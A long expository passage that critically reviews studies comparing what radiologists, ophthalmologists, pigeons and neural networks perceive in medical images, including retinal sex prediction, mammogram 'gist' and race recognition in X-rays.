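Researchers can find out what information a reader relies on by removing some of it and measuring how much worse the reader performs. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, did this with breast X-rays. Ten radiologists and a set of trained networks judged the same 720 examinations for cancer, some of them blurred. The blurring filter weakens fine detail more than coarse detail. It multiplies each component of the image by exp(−D²/2D₀²), where D is how fine the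 component is and D₀ is the cut-off, so detail at the cut-off keeps 61% of its strength and finer detail keeps less. The study used unblurred images and eight strengths of blur, with cut-offs corresponding to detail between 0.17 and 4 millimetres across on the breast.

The networks judged every examination at all nine levels of blur. Each radiologist saw each examination only once, at a level chosen at random, because a second look would have been influenced by the first. To make up for the missing readings, Makino and colleagues used a statistical model in which the probability of calling a breast cancerous depended on the type of lesion, the case, the reader's leanings and the blur. This allowed them to isolate the effect of the blur.

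That effect depended on the kind of lesion. Microcalcifications are specks of calcium so small that radiologists often have to zoom in to see them clearly, and blurring made them harder for both radiologists and networks to detect. Soft tissue lesions are larger and more diffuse. Blurring them hurt the networks' performance but had almost no effect on the radiologists', so the networks were using fine detail that the radiologists ignored. Much of that detail lay outside the regions the radiologists found suspicious. Seven radiologists marked up to three such regions per image in 120 of the examinations, and blurring everything outside them hurt the networks' performance on soft tissue lesions about as much as blurring the entire image.

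Makino and colleagues rule out the explanation that the machines detected detail too fine for the eye. The radiologists could see the detail but did not use it. An earlier study found that radiologists notice blur once it corresponds to 0.4 millimetres of movement, and Makino and colleagues' results held when they excluded the three blurs milder than that. The threshold is only a rough guide here because it comes from simulated motion, which blurs an image differently, but the strongest blur was ten times as large.

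The networks may not have needed the fine detail they relied on. When Makino and colleagues retrained them on blurred images, which left only coarser features, the new networks separated soft tissue cancers from other cases about as well as the originals had. The experiment shows that people and networks use different features, but it gives no sign that the extra detail made the networks more accurate.

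The result for the radiologists rests on few readings. The study had only 30 cases of malignant soft tissue lesions, and with ten readers spread over nine levels of blur, there were about 33 readings of these cases per level. A modest effect of blur on the radiologists could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Nodules that radiologists look at and do not report

The most direct evidence for the remaining explanation in the table, that the expert's visual system registers something she does not report, comes from lung scans. According to *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning*, a radiologist can miss a lesion because she never looks at it or because she looks straight at it and moves on. Unreported perception can explain only the second kind of miss.

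DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, tracked the eyes of six radiologists, with an average of 9.3 years' experience, and six people with no medical background as they searched 18 chest CT scans. Nine scans were normal, and the other nine contained 16 nodules between them. According to Radiology Business, DiGirolamo tried to separate out conscious thought by having the radiologists left-click on nodules and right-click on any place where they had considered reporting one. The researchers were interested in the nodules that a radiologist had neither recognised nor considered.

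The six radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average, or about 57 misses in total. DiGirolamo and colleagues compared how the radiologists' eyes behaved at missed nodules and at the same locations in normal scans. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

| Group and measure | Missed nodule | Normal tissue | p |
|---|---|---|---|
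| Radiologists, looking time (ms) | 228 | 175 | 0.005 |
| Radiologists, pupil area (pixels) | 1,446 | 1,349 | 0.04 |
| Novices, looking time (ms) | 197 | 180 | 0.64 |
| Novices, pupil area (pixels) | 1,426 | 1,714 | 0.23 |

The radiologists' eyes stayed about 50 milliseconds longer on nodules that they went on to miss, which is reasonable evidence that something about the nodules affected them. Their wider pupils, a sign of arousal, are weaker evidence because pupil area is a very noisy measure in groups of six. The novices' pupil areas differed by 288 pixels in the opposite direction, three times the radiologists' difference, and even that was within chance. A significant difference among radiologists and a non-significant one among novices also do not show that the two groups differ from each other.

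DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that non-conscious processes detect the nodules, and that radiological training produces this ability. Less dramatic explanations are also possible. *Pupil diameter changes reflect difficulty and diagnostic accuracy during medical image interpretation* (Brunyé, Eddy and colleagues, 2016) linked pathologists' pupil diameter to how hard a biopsy was to interpret. A radiologist's gaze may likewise stay on a missed nodule because the surrounding patch of lung is confusing. She may also have had a faint conscious impression of the nodule that fell below her threshold for reporting it. The right-clicks were meant to record such impressions, but this one may have fallen below her threshold for right-clicking too.

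A forced-choice test, in which the radiologist must pick between the nodule she missed and a patch of normal lung shown beside it, would help decide this. If she did better than chance, the information was available to her, but she had needed more of it before reporting a nodule. If she did no better than chance while her eyes still lingered on the nodule, the case for a separate non-conscious process would be much stronger.

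*Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules*, an earlier conference abstract (DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, 2023), reported that a machine-learning program could locate 78% of missed nodules from radiologists' gaze and pupils, without access to the scan. This would be impressive if the program rarely flagged healthy tissue, but the abstract gives no false-alarm rate, and a program that flagged every spot would find every nodule. The approach is sound in principle, because gaze cannot carry information about a nodule unless the visual system has extracted some. A program that succeeded with few false alarms would therefore show that radiologists' visual systems extract information missing from their reports.

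### Pigeons trained on lung scans

DiGirolamo has since turned to pigeons, whose visual system he considers similar to the unconscious part of human vision, according to Popular Science. In the resulting study, *An animal model of radiological medical image reading*, Qadri and colleagues (2026) showed six pigeons short films that scrolled through sections of a chest CT. Three birds got food for pecking when the film contained a nodule, and the other three for pecking when it did not. There were 12 scans, half of them with a nodule, according to *What Can Pigeons Teach Us About Detecting Lung Cancer?* (Lorenz, 2026). The birds learned the task and applied it to new scans. Without further training, they also responded correctly to emphysema (damaged air sacs) and ground-glass nodules (hazy patches).

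DiGirolamo told Popular Science that these conditions look totally different from a solid nodule to the human eye, but he suspects that all three share a visual sign that radiologists may pick up unconsciously. That sign could be as simple as a texture that differs from normal lung. Dunne also reports, in *Pigeons help prevent radiologists from missing malignancies on CT scans*, that the researchers started with eight birds and six learned the task. If so, the results describe those six.

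The pigeon experiment provides little evidence about whether radiologists perceive things they don't report, because a pigeon only pecks and gives no separate report to compare with its pecking. It is better evidence that teaching in words is unnecessary, since an animal with no concept of a lung can learn to recognise a nodule from food rewards alone.

Pigeons do not learn every medical sign this way. The 2015 study *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* is best known for its result on microscope slides of breast tissue, where individual birds reached about 85% accuracy, according to Dunne. The same method failed with suspicious densities in mammograms, according to HealthManagement's *One for the birds*, because the birds memorised the training images and could not classify new ones. In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans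 and pigeons*, birds learned to classify ultrasound films of the heart when software had marked part of the picture but failed on unmarked films, while people could classify both.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Some radiologists say they get a hunch about a mammogram before they have found anything in it. Evans, Haygood, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested such hunches by showing each image for half a second. The radiologists distinguished normal from abnormal mammograms with a d′ of about 1, but they located the abnormality no better than chance. They also distinguished normal from abnormal cases better than chance when the image showed only the patient's cancer-free breast.

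The radiologists' ability to identify abnormal mammograms at a glance is real but much too weak for screening. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, or at best 69% accuracy on single images when half are abnormal. BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in 'Blink of an Eye'* (2016), a hospital newsletter, says the radiologists, who averaged about 20 years' experience, identified abnormal mammograms about 75% of the time. If 75% is the hit rate, a d′ of 1 implies that they also called about 37% of normal mammograms abnormal.

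The radiologists pick up what Evans and colleagues call the "gist" of the image. ecancer's *Radiologists detect breast cancer in blink of an eye* reports that performance in their experiments did not depend on symmetry between the breasts or on tissue density, but that the fine texture of the tissue did help. Texture would explain why the radiologists could not point to anything, because it is spread over the whole breast.

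This is a milder form of unreported perception than the one DiGirolamo proposes. The radiologists were aware of an impression and could express it as a rating when asked. Routine reports list findings, though, and an impression with no location is hard to report as one. Later studies found that radiologists had such impressions even of mammograms that contained nothing to report. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues had 23 radiologists glance at mammograms that had originally passed as normal, from women who later developed breast cancer. The radiologists' impressions carried some signal of cancer even when the mammogram showed no visible sign of it. Raat, Farr and colleagues, in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse or a first impression* (2021), again found a weak signal and saw no consistent benefit from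 unlimited viewing.

Changing the picture might help experts perceive what they otherwise miss. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, filtered out coarse structure, the reverse of Makino's blur, and showed the results to 34 radiologists. Two of the four filters improved detection in mammograms taken two to three years before the cancer appeared. A filter cannot add information about the patient, so if the improvement is real, the ordinary mammogram already contained a signal that the radiologists were not fully using. But the improvement may be due to chance. The filters set at 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per degree helped with these early images, while those at 1 and 2 lowered performance overall, and it is hard to see why the benefit would disappear and return as the filter gets stronger.

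The gist signal is also unreliable from one viewing to the next. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists glimpsed the same mammograms on two occasions. Only 13 of them reached 0.6, the usual minimum for reliability, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency between their two sets of ratings. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31. In terms of the ideal-observer model, these readers have a lot of internal noise.

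Averaging the ratings of several readers reduces the noise that differs between them. If the agreement between any two readers is r, the reliability of the average of m readers is m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r), so if ten radiologists agree at 0.31, their average rating would have a reliability of about 0.82. This suggests that they are responding to the same thing in the images, though it may not always be cancer. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* supports this, as it found that computer measurements of the whole image predicted how radiologists would rate it.

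Untrained observers do worse than radiologists when judging these glimpses, so the skill comes with experience. Radiologists presumably learned it from the cases they read, because a healthy-looking breast has no sign that a teacher could point to.

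## Whether people can learn to see what the model uses

The simplest explanation for why ophthalmologists can't tell a person's sex from the retina is that nobody has taught them how. Delavari and colleagues tested this by teaching them, after first using a network to find something to teach.

### From a network to fourteen hypotheses

Delavari and colleagues trained their network on only 3,306 photographs, while the one that scored 0.97 had about 540 times as many. To compensate, they started with a network already trained to classify everyday pictures and retrained it on retinal photographs. They left out diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on diseases more common in one sex, and they mirrored every photograph of a right eye so that the optic disc always fell on the same side. The AUC was 0.66 on test photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on photographs from Vancouver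 General Hospital.

As a check, they trained a second network on the same photographs with the labels shuffled. With nothing to learn, it should have scored about 0.5, but it scored 0.42 on the hospital photographs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.351 to 0.495. That interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every photograph as independent. An earlier version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), shows that the 240 test photographs came from only 120 patients. The real network's scores are far enough above 0.5 that this hardly matters for them, but the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 could easily be chance.

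Delavari and colleagues then used two standard tools to investigate what the network had learned. The first was a saliency map, which shows the regions of an image that most affected the score. The software calculates how much the score would change if each feature the network detects were slightly stronger, then marks where those features lie. The maps highlighted mainly the optic disc and the vessels, and to some extent the fovea. The second tool, feature visualisation, keeps the network's weights fixed and changes a photograph's pixels in small steps to raise the score for "male" or "female". Photographs pushed towards "male" acquired thick tubes resembling vessels and a sharper disc, while in those pushed towards "female" the disc faded and no tubes appeared.

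Neither tool gives a description that a teacher could use. A saliency map shows where the network found information but not what the information was, and people can read almost anything into the strange pictures that feature visualisation produces. The tubes should be interpreted with particular caution, because methods of this kind may simply be prone to drawing vessels. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier technique for making diseased retinas look healthy, which covered the damage with unnatural blood vessels.

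Delavari and colleagues therefore used the pictures only as a source of ideas. They formed two general impressions, that men have more prominent vessels and a more prominent disc, and turned these into 14 hypotheses they could check by measurement.

### Five signs that held up

A separate program traced the vessels in each photograph and counted the branches and the nodes where they join. Delavari and colleagues compared men and women on 100 photographs that the network had never used, then tested the nine hypotheses that passed on 400 more. Five passed the second test. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, with a minus sign where it went against the prediction.

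| Prediction | First 100 photographs | Next 400 | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men have more vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Men have more nodes | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Men have a greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessels cover more of the upper quarter nearest the temple in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| The ring around the disc is darker in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
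| Men have a larger disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessels cover more of the whole photograph in men | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Women have a larger vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | −0.02 | No |
| Vessels cover more of the lower quarter nearest the temple in men | 0.51 | −0.05 | No |

Every difference except the darker ring shrank by at least two-thirds. Some shrinkage was inevitable because, with 50 photographs of each sex, a difference had to measure at least 0.33 to pass the first test, so one with a true size of 0.27 could pass only if chance exaggerated it. But chance would rarely turn 0.27 into 1.07, so the two sets of photographs may also have differed in some way.

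The evidence for the five is uneven. Branches and nodes are almost the same measurement, with averages of 351 and 349 in men. The p-values also match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is legitimate, because the hypotheses stated a direction in advance, but ordinary two-sided tests would leave only the branches, the nodes and the darker ring. (The results for the first 100 photographs actually contain ten p-values below 0.05. The tenth, for vessel coverage of the macula, never reached the second test.)

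### A fifteen-minute lesson

The participants were 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. They first looked at 100 pairs of photographs and had to pick the man's retina in each, with no time limit and no feedback. The ophthalmologists got 51.6% right and the novices 52.0%. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, in which they watched a short presentation that described and illustrated the signs, and practised on 50 pairs with the correct answer shown after each. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists got 65.9% right and the novices 66.2%.

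The improvement is too large and consistent to be luck. It means that people can see at least part of the difference between men's and women's retinas on an ordinary screen, and that ophthalmologists had missed it because they lacked teaching or practice.

After the lesson, people's scores differed little. If everyone had the same ability, chance alone would give scores over 100 pairs a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and the actual figure was about 4 in both groups. The final scores therefore showed hardly any real differences in ability, which may be why a general test of object recognition did not predict who improved most.

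The ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage, before or after. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing, the job of telling male from female day-old chicks, which people thought was very hard and required long experience. Biederman and Shiffrar found one simple feature that distinguishes the sexes and explained it to novices. Delavari and colleagues report that the novices quickly performed about as well as professionals with many years of experience, so the difficulty had been in finding the rule rather than applying it.

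The comparison explains well why novices could match ophthalmologists, but it is much less encouraging about how far teaching can go. Learning one sign brought novices up to professional level at sexing chicks. None of the five retinal signs is nearly as useful, and a person who had learned all five still misjudged one pair in three.

### What the improvement came from

The trained people performed about as well as the network, since 66% in forced choice is equivalent to an AUC of 0.66. Delavari and colleagues note that this fits the idea that people learned all the knowledge extracted from the network. But two observers can reach the same score by using different features, and there are reasons to doubt that the people and the network used the same ones.

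One reason is that the signs seem too weak to account for the result. Each difference in the table is the d′ of someone who measures that sign perfectly and uses nothing else. If the signs are independent of one another, an observer who weights them ideally has

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …).

For the five that held up, measured on the 400 photographs, this gives 0.55, or 65% of pairs correct. The three measurements of branching largely repeat one another, and counting only one lowers the figure to about 62%. People judging by eye surely measure less accurately than software, yet they scored 66%. Either the pairs they saw were easier than the 400 photographs, or they had picked up something that was not in the presentation.

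People could have learned the task from the practice pairs. No group practised with feedback but without the lesson, and corrected examples alone had been enough for Chen's students. No group took the test twice without training in between, either. A researcher would need four groups to find out what taught people the task: one given only the lesson, one given only the feedback, one given both and one given neither.

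Both groups did much better on the practice pairs than they did minutes later. The ophthalmologists got 74% of the practice pairs right and the novices 80%. Feedback came after each answer, so it could not have helped with that pair. Perhaps the practice pairs were clearer examples, or perhaps people drifted away from the right criteria once nobody was correcting them. If they drifted, 66% understates what they had learned to see.

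It is also uncertain whether the network used these signs. Its Vancouver training photographs came from patients with an average age of 82, while the patients in the two sets used to test the signs averaged 43. A real difference between men and women in their forties might not be what the network relied on in people twice that age. The disc and the vessels are also the most conspicuous things in a retinal photograph, so an ophthalmologist asked to guess at sex differences might have listed them without a network's help.

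### How many weak cues it would take

Ipek Oruç, the study's senior author, sees the gap between 66% and 100% as a sign that more differences remain to be discovered, according to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, where she works.

A score of 66% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.58, and an AUC of 0.97 to about 2.66. A person who could count vessel branches perfectly, and used only that, would have a d′ of 0.272 and get 58% of pairs right. With k independent cues of the same strength,

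d′ = 0.272 × √k,

so it takes about five cues to reach 66% and (2.66 / 0.272)² ≈ 96 to reach 0.97. This would explain why nobody noticed the difference. Each cue is nearly useless alone, and no one can weigh 96 of them in their head.

The number 96 is an illustration, though, not an estimate of what the large network does. It combines an effect measured in healthy eyes in Vancouver with a score from British volunteers and American patients, most of them diabetic. The calculation also assumes that each cue follows a bell curve of equal width in men and women, that the observer measures every cue without error and weights it ideally, and that the cues are independent within each sex.

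The last assumption matters most. If every pair of cues has a correlation of r, the combined strength becomes

d′² = k × d² / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

which can never exceed d²/r however many cues there are. With a correlation of only 0.1, an unlimited supply of cues like the branch count would never get past an AUC of 0.73. To reach 0.97, the correlation would have to be about 0.01 or less. Features of the same eye are unlikely to be that independent, since a longer eyeball, for example, shifts several of them at once. So a hundred equally feeble signs is probably the wrong picture. The network must have some stronger cues, or cues that correct one another's errors.

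### Colour and the shape of the eye

A Japanese study that preceded Delavari's contains an example of both. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) tried to make the same prediction as the network using only features that ophthalmologists already knew how to measure. They photographed the right eyes of 76 men and 36 women, with an average age of 26. They then measured the colour of the retina at eight points around the disc, the shape of the disc, and the angles and curves of the main vessels, which took an expert about ten minutes per photograph.

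Just beside the optic disc, on the side towards the temple, women's retinas were brighter in red than men's by about a third of a standard deviation, a difference that chance could explain. The difference was larger in green and blue. When Yamashita and colleagues divided the red by the total of all three colours, men's retinas were redder by about one standard deviation. The division cancels much of the variation in overall brightness, which affects all three colours together. Red brightness is little use alone, but combined with the other two colours it gives a cue that would correctly tell the man from the woman in about 76% of pairs. About seven independent cues of that strength would be enough to get 97% of pairs right, an AUC of 0.97.

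The full statistical model combined colour with the shape of the disc and the position of the arteries. Its AUC was 0.78, hardly better than that one ratio. Yamashita and colleagues offer anatomical reasons for the differences. Men have a thinner choroid, the layer of vessels behind the retina, so its large red vessels show through more. Women's eyes are shaped more like a rugby ball, which brings the arteries on the temple side closer to the macula.

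These effects may well be inflated. Nearly all the volunteers were short-sighted, and only 36 were women. Delavari and colleagues also point out that the study made about 40 comparisons on one set of photographs without correcting for the false positives that so many tests produce. Yamashita's colour differences were never tested in a second round like the one in which Delavari's branch count fell from 1.07 to 0.27.

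Later studies from the same group support the general result. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) followed 109 schoolchildren and predicted their sex each year from 54 measurements. The AUC was 0.56 at age eight and a half, 0.46 a year later, then 0.66, and 0.73 at eleven and a half. With so few children, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the first two are indistinguishable from guessing. The later rise is consistent with a bodily difference between the sexes, which one would expect to grow around the start of puberty. At the final age, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and chance alone would produce two or three. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that many small differences add up, including ones too small to be significant individually.

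*Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* used measured features of the retina to tell men from women among Japanese adults aged 40 and over. The features reached 80.4%, compared with 97% for AI, and the paper infers that the known features are not sufficient. The study turned the measurements into an index of how masculine a retina looks. Within each sex, people with more masculine retinas tended to have longer eyes, so the index probably partly reflects the size and shape of the eyeball. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the same group (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) used the index to look for links with disease in 1,653 healthy eyes.

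### A second attempt at teaching

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) responded to Yamashita's 2020 paper in a published letter with the same title. They trained a network on UK Biobank photographs and reported an accuracy of 82.9%. Before training, they subtracted a blurred copy of each photograph from itself, which sharpens the vessels and evens out the colour. They found no colour difference between the sexes in the processed photographs, so a network can do well without the cue that was strongest in Yamashita's data. However, the network's answers on processed and unprocessed photographs overlapped little, which suggests that it uses colour when colour is available.

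To find which parts of the image the network used to tell men from women, Dieck and colleagues slid a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how the network's score changed at each position. Covering the area around the disc changed the score strongly in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half. They marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the size, shape and spacing of the two barely separated men from women. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly, they settled on the angles between the main vessels leaving the disc.

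The researchers also tested a genetic explanation. Each cell in a woman's body normally silences one of its two X chromosomes at random, which might give the retina a patchwork that men's retinas lack. People with Turner syndrome have a single X and so no patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from such patients as female, so it can't depend on the patchwork.

Dieck and colleagues then put a quiz online. It taught visitors to look at features such as the angle between the veins on the nose side of the disc, gave them 50 photographs with feedback and tested them on 50 more. About 210 people completed it, and their average score was 54%, better than chance but much worse than the result in Vancouver. If the quiz showed one photograph at a time, with equal numbers of men and women, 54% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, compared with 0.58 for the people trained in Delavari's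 study and 1.9 for Dieck's own network. Ophthalmologists again did no better than anyone else.

The letter mentions that the top scorers reached around 70%. This is not evidence of talent, because if 210 people of equal ability took a 50-question test and averaged 54%, the best of them would score about 70% by chance. The participants' pooled answers, which were only 58% correct, are more informative. If people had made independent mistakes, pooling so many answers would have produced a nearly perfect score. They were therefore mostly failing on the same photographs, which suggests that the rule they had learned was weak and that carelessness in applying it was a minor problem.

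Neither experiment shows how well people could do with proper training. Delavari's pupils saw 100 photographs with feedback and Dieck's saw 50, far fewer than even Chen's best students would have needed to match specialists. People who took Dieck's quiz several times improved, though they were probably more motivated than most. Several thousand photographs with feedback, spread over weeks, would be a fairer test of whether people catch up with the networks or level off far below them.

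### Where the signal is

Saliency maps for several networks that predict sex from retinal photographs highlight different regions. Delavari and colleagues report that the maps in the original study highlighted the disc in 78% of photographs and the vessels in 71%. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the important region was the fovea for Korot's network and the disc for Munk's. Ilanchezian (2021) concluded that such maps had tentatively linked the predictions to the disc, the macula and the vessels, but that conclusive evidence was lacking. Those three regions are nearly all the landmarks a healthy retina has, so a map that highlights them does little to narrow down what the network uses.

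Doctors mostly use the maps to check that a model relies on plausible anatomy and not on artefacts, as the review *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* recommends. The maps can expose a gross mistake, such as a network relying on a caption in the corner of the image. But a map that highlights the optic disc doesn't show whether the network is responding to the disc's shape or merely to how brightly the camera exposed it.

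Ilanchezian instead used a BagNet, a network that scores many small patches of an image separately and averages the results, so each patch's contribution can be calculated exactly. It did about as well as a conventional network. Patches containing the disc gave the most evidence for "male" and patches of the macula the most for "female", but how these patches differ between the sexes remained unknown. A network limited to small patches cannot measure the angle between two distant vessels, so the layout of the vessels, which both Yamashita and Dieck emphasised, is evidently not essential.

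Colour isn't essential either, judging by Dieck's network, and the Singapore networks still worked without fine detail and, less well, without the disc. The information about sex seems to be spread across the retina in several overlapping forms, so a network that lacks one can use others. This makes it hard to identify a single essential feature by removing information from the images, and a successful lesson need not teach the same features that any particular network uses.

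Some of the information is in the depth of the retina, which a fundus photograph hardly records. The fovea is a small pit, and OCT shows its profile in cross-section. Networks trained on OCT scans from about 2,300 people identified sex with up to 85.6% accuracy, and scans through the pit were more useful than scans further out. Saliency maps highlighted the pit's inner contour. Accuracy was 73% from a single cross-section, 61% from a face-on infrared photograph of the same eyes, and at most 62% from retinal thickness alone. The pit's shape therefore seems to be a better clue than thickness, although part of the evidence comes from saliency maps, which have limitations.

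*Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women's maculas are thinner than men's even after adjustment for the length of the eye, so women's smaller eyes do not fully explain the difference. It found no sex difference in how densely blood vessels fill the macula, and earlier studies have conflicting results on which sex has the higher vessel density. This is a reason to be careful with the idea that men have richer retinal vessels.

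### Showing the same eye as a man's and a woman's

A better teaching aid than a saliency map would be a picture of what a given retina would look like if its owner were of the other sex. Researchers call such a picture a counterfactual image. Ilanchezian and colleagues made them for eye diseases, turning healthy retinas into diseased ones and the reverse. Their method adds noise to a photograph, stopping halfway to pure noise, and then has an image generator remove it in small steps. At each step the software nudges the picture in the direction

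λ₁ × (towards the target class) − λ₂ × (away from the original photograph),

where a classifier supplies the first term and the two λs set the balance. The result should be a realistic retina that differs from the original only in what makes the classifier change its answer. When Ilanchezian and colleagues mixed the results with real photographs and asked ophthalmologists and AI specialists to pick the odd one out, the specialists could not reliably do so.

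The same method could in principle turn an image of a man's retina into an image of a woman's. The pair would have none of the ordinary variation between patients that hides weak cues, so a student could flick between the two images and see what changed. But an ordinary classifier often switches its answer after changes too slight for anyone to see, so Ilanchezian and colleagues had to guide the process with a second classifier trained to ignore such changes. Classifiers of that type are considerably less accurate. If part of the signal for sex is a large number of very faint differences, the edited images would tend to omit them and show students only the differences that are easiest to see.

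Automated searches for new signs of retinal disease have a similar bias. In *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues found that methods which look for anything unusual in a scan do best with signs with strong contrast and clear edges, and still do poorly with less distinct ones. The signs these methods find best are also the ones a person would have the best chance of finding without help.

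## Whether the model reads the patient or the circumstances of the picture

Nobody has fully identified what networks use to tell men's retinas from women's. If a clinic photographed men and women differently, a network could tell them apart without using anything in the retina. Experts' failure to see a difference doesn't help determine whether a network is using the retina or the imaging process, because traces of the imaging process can be invisible too. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can exploit imaging cues that are not obvious to people.

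### Signals, proxies and shortcuts

A network can recognise a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray from the disease itself or from something that goes with it. Air that has escaped from the lung appears as a dark margin at its edge, and a network that responds to this margin has found a real bodily signal of the disease. Lungs collapse without an injury most often in tall, thin young men, so a network could also do better than chance by responding to a long, narrow chest. The chest shape would be a proxy, a real feature of the body that is associated with the disease but not part of it.

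Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which appears on the X-ray. A network that responds to the drain is using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the disease process. The drain is there because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Such a network would score well on stored X-rays, many of which show patients already being treated, but miss the patients who still need treatment. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, lists chest drains among the documented cases.

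Many researchers also call proxies "shortcuts". *RoentMod*, which edits chest X-rays to expose shortcut learning, counts age, sex and body size among its causes, along with medical devices and differences between hospitals. But a proxy works wherever the same association holds among patients, while a shortcut based on the imaging works only as long as people keep taking images the same way.

A little arithmetic shows how much either could explain. Suppose a share a of the people with some trait have a certain feature, and a share b of the people without the trait have it. A network detects the feature with an AUC of A and uses nothing else. The feature helps only in pairs where one person has it and the other does not. It points the right way in a(1 − b) of all pairs and the wrong way in b(1 − a), and the difference between these is a − b. The network's AUC for the trait is therefore

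0.5 + (a − b)(A − 0.5).

If a hospital used a portable machine for 60% of its sick patients and 20% of its healthy ones, a network that recognised the machine perfectly would detect sickness with an AUC of 0.70. A single feature of this kind can produce an AUC near 1 only if it separates the two groups almost completely.

### Race in X-rays

Race is the hardest case to interpret. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) defines race as a social, political and legal construct, and uses patients' self-reported race. Race in this sense is not a feature of the body, so any bodily feature that predicts it is a proxy. That feature might come from ancestry, or from diet, work, poverty or medical care.

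Gichoya and colleagues used nine collections of images. The three largest contained chest X-rays from 53,073 patients in Boston, 65,400 at Stanford and 90,518 at Emory University in Atlanta. The networks classified these patients as Asian, Black or White, but for the other types of image they only distinguished Black patients from White ones.

| Images | AUC on patients from the same source | AUC on patients from other sources |
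|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole scan | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammograms, whole examination | 0.81 | – |

Networks recognised patients' race from X-rays of the hand and neck with AUCs of about 0.9. A network trained in Boston still recognised Black patients in Atlanta with an AUC of 0.98, so it can't have depended on some quirk of the Boston hospital.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for proxies in two ways. They tried to predict race from the suspected proxy alone, where a low score counts against the proxy. They also tested networks on images in which the proxy could not help, and a high score there counts against it.

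| Suspected proxy | AUC from the proxy alone | AUC from images when it cannot help |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99, within groups of similar index |
| Recorded diseases | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95, in patients with no finding |
| Bone density | – | 0.96 and 0.95, with the brightest areas clipped |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | – |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 | – |

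The combination in the last row has a d′ of about 0.54, while a chest X-ray network with an AUC of 0.98 has a d′ of 2.90. If the combined proxies were independent of everything else the network used, removing them would leave a d′ of √(2.90² − 0.54²), or about 2.85, and the AUC would hardly change. The recorded proxies therefore explain very little of the result.

Networks may still use the same proxies in a form that the records do not capture. For example, a diagnostic label indicates only whether the heart is enlarged, while the X-ray shows by how much. The test of bone density was also crude. Gichoya and colleagues clipped the image at 60% brightness and acknowledge that they could not check whether some bone remained visible.

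A network trained on a Boston dataset in which the races had equal rates of disease reached an AUC of only 0.75, which fits poorly with the paper's other results. The main text does not discuss this figure. It could mean that disease matters more than it appeared to in the other tests, but then the networks should have struggled with patients who had no finding, and they did not. The AUC may instead have been low because equalising the groups meant discarding most of the training images.

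### Images that people could not recognise

Gichoya and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with some of the detail removed, to find out where in the image the information lay. The networks performed well on blurred images until the blurring was severe. They also performed well on images put through a high-pass filter, which leaves only edges and texture, even when the filtering was so heavy that the radiologists on the team could not tell the images were X-rays.

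Shrinking the images had little effect down to 160 × 160 pixels, where the AUC was still above 0.95. Even with 4 × 4 pixels, or 16 numbers, the networks did better than chance. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. Covering the regions that saliency maps had highlighted lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above.

Training partly explains the high-pass result. The networks had learned from thousands of labelled images filtered in the same way, and the radiologists had no such practice. What remains after heavy filtering can also be too faint to see on a screen, although the numbers are still in the file, as with the CT scans that differed by one grey level.

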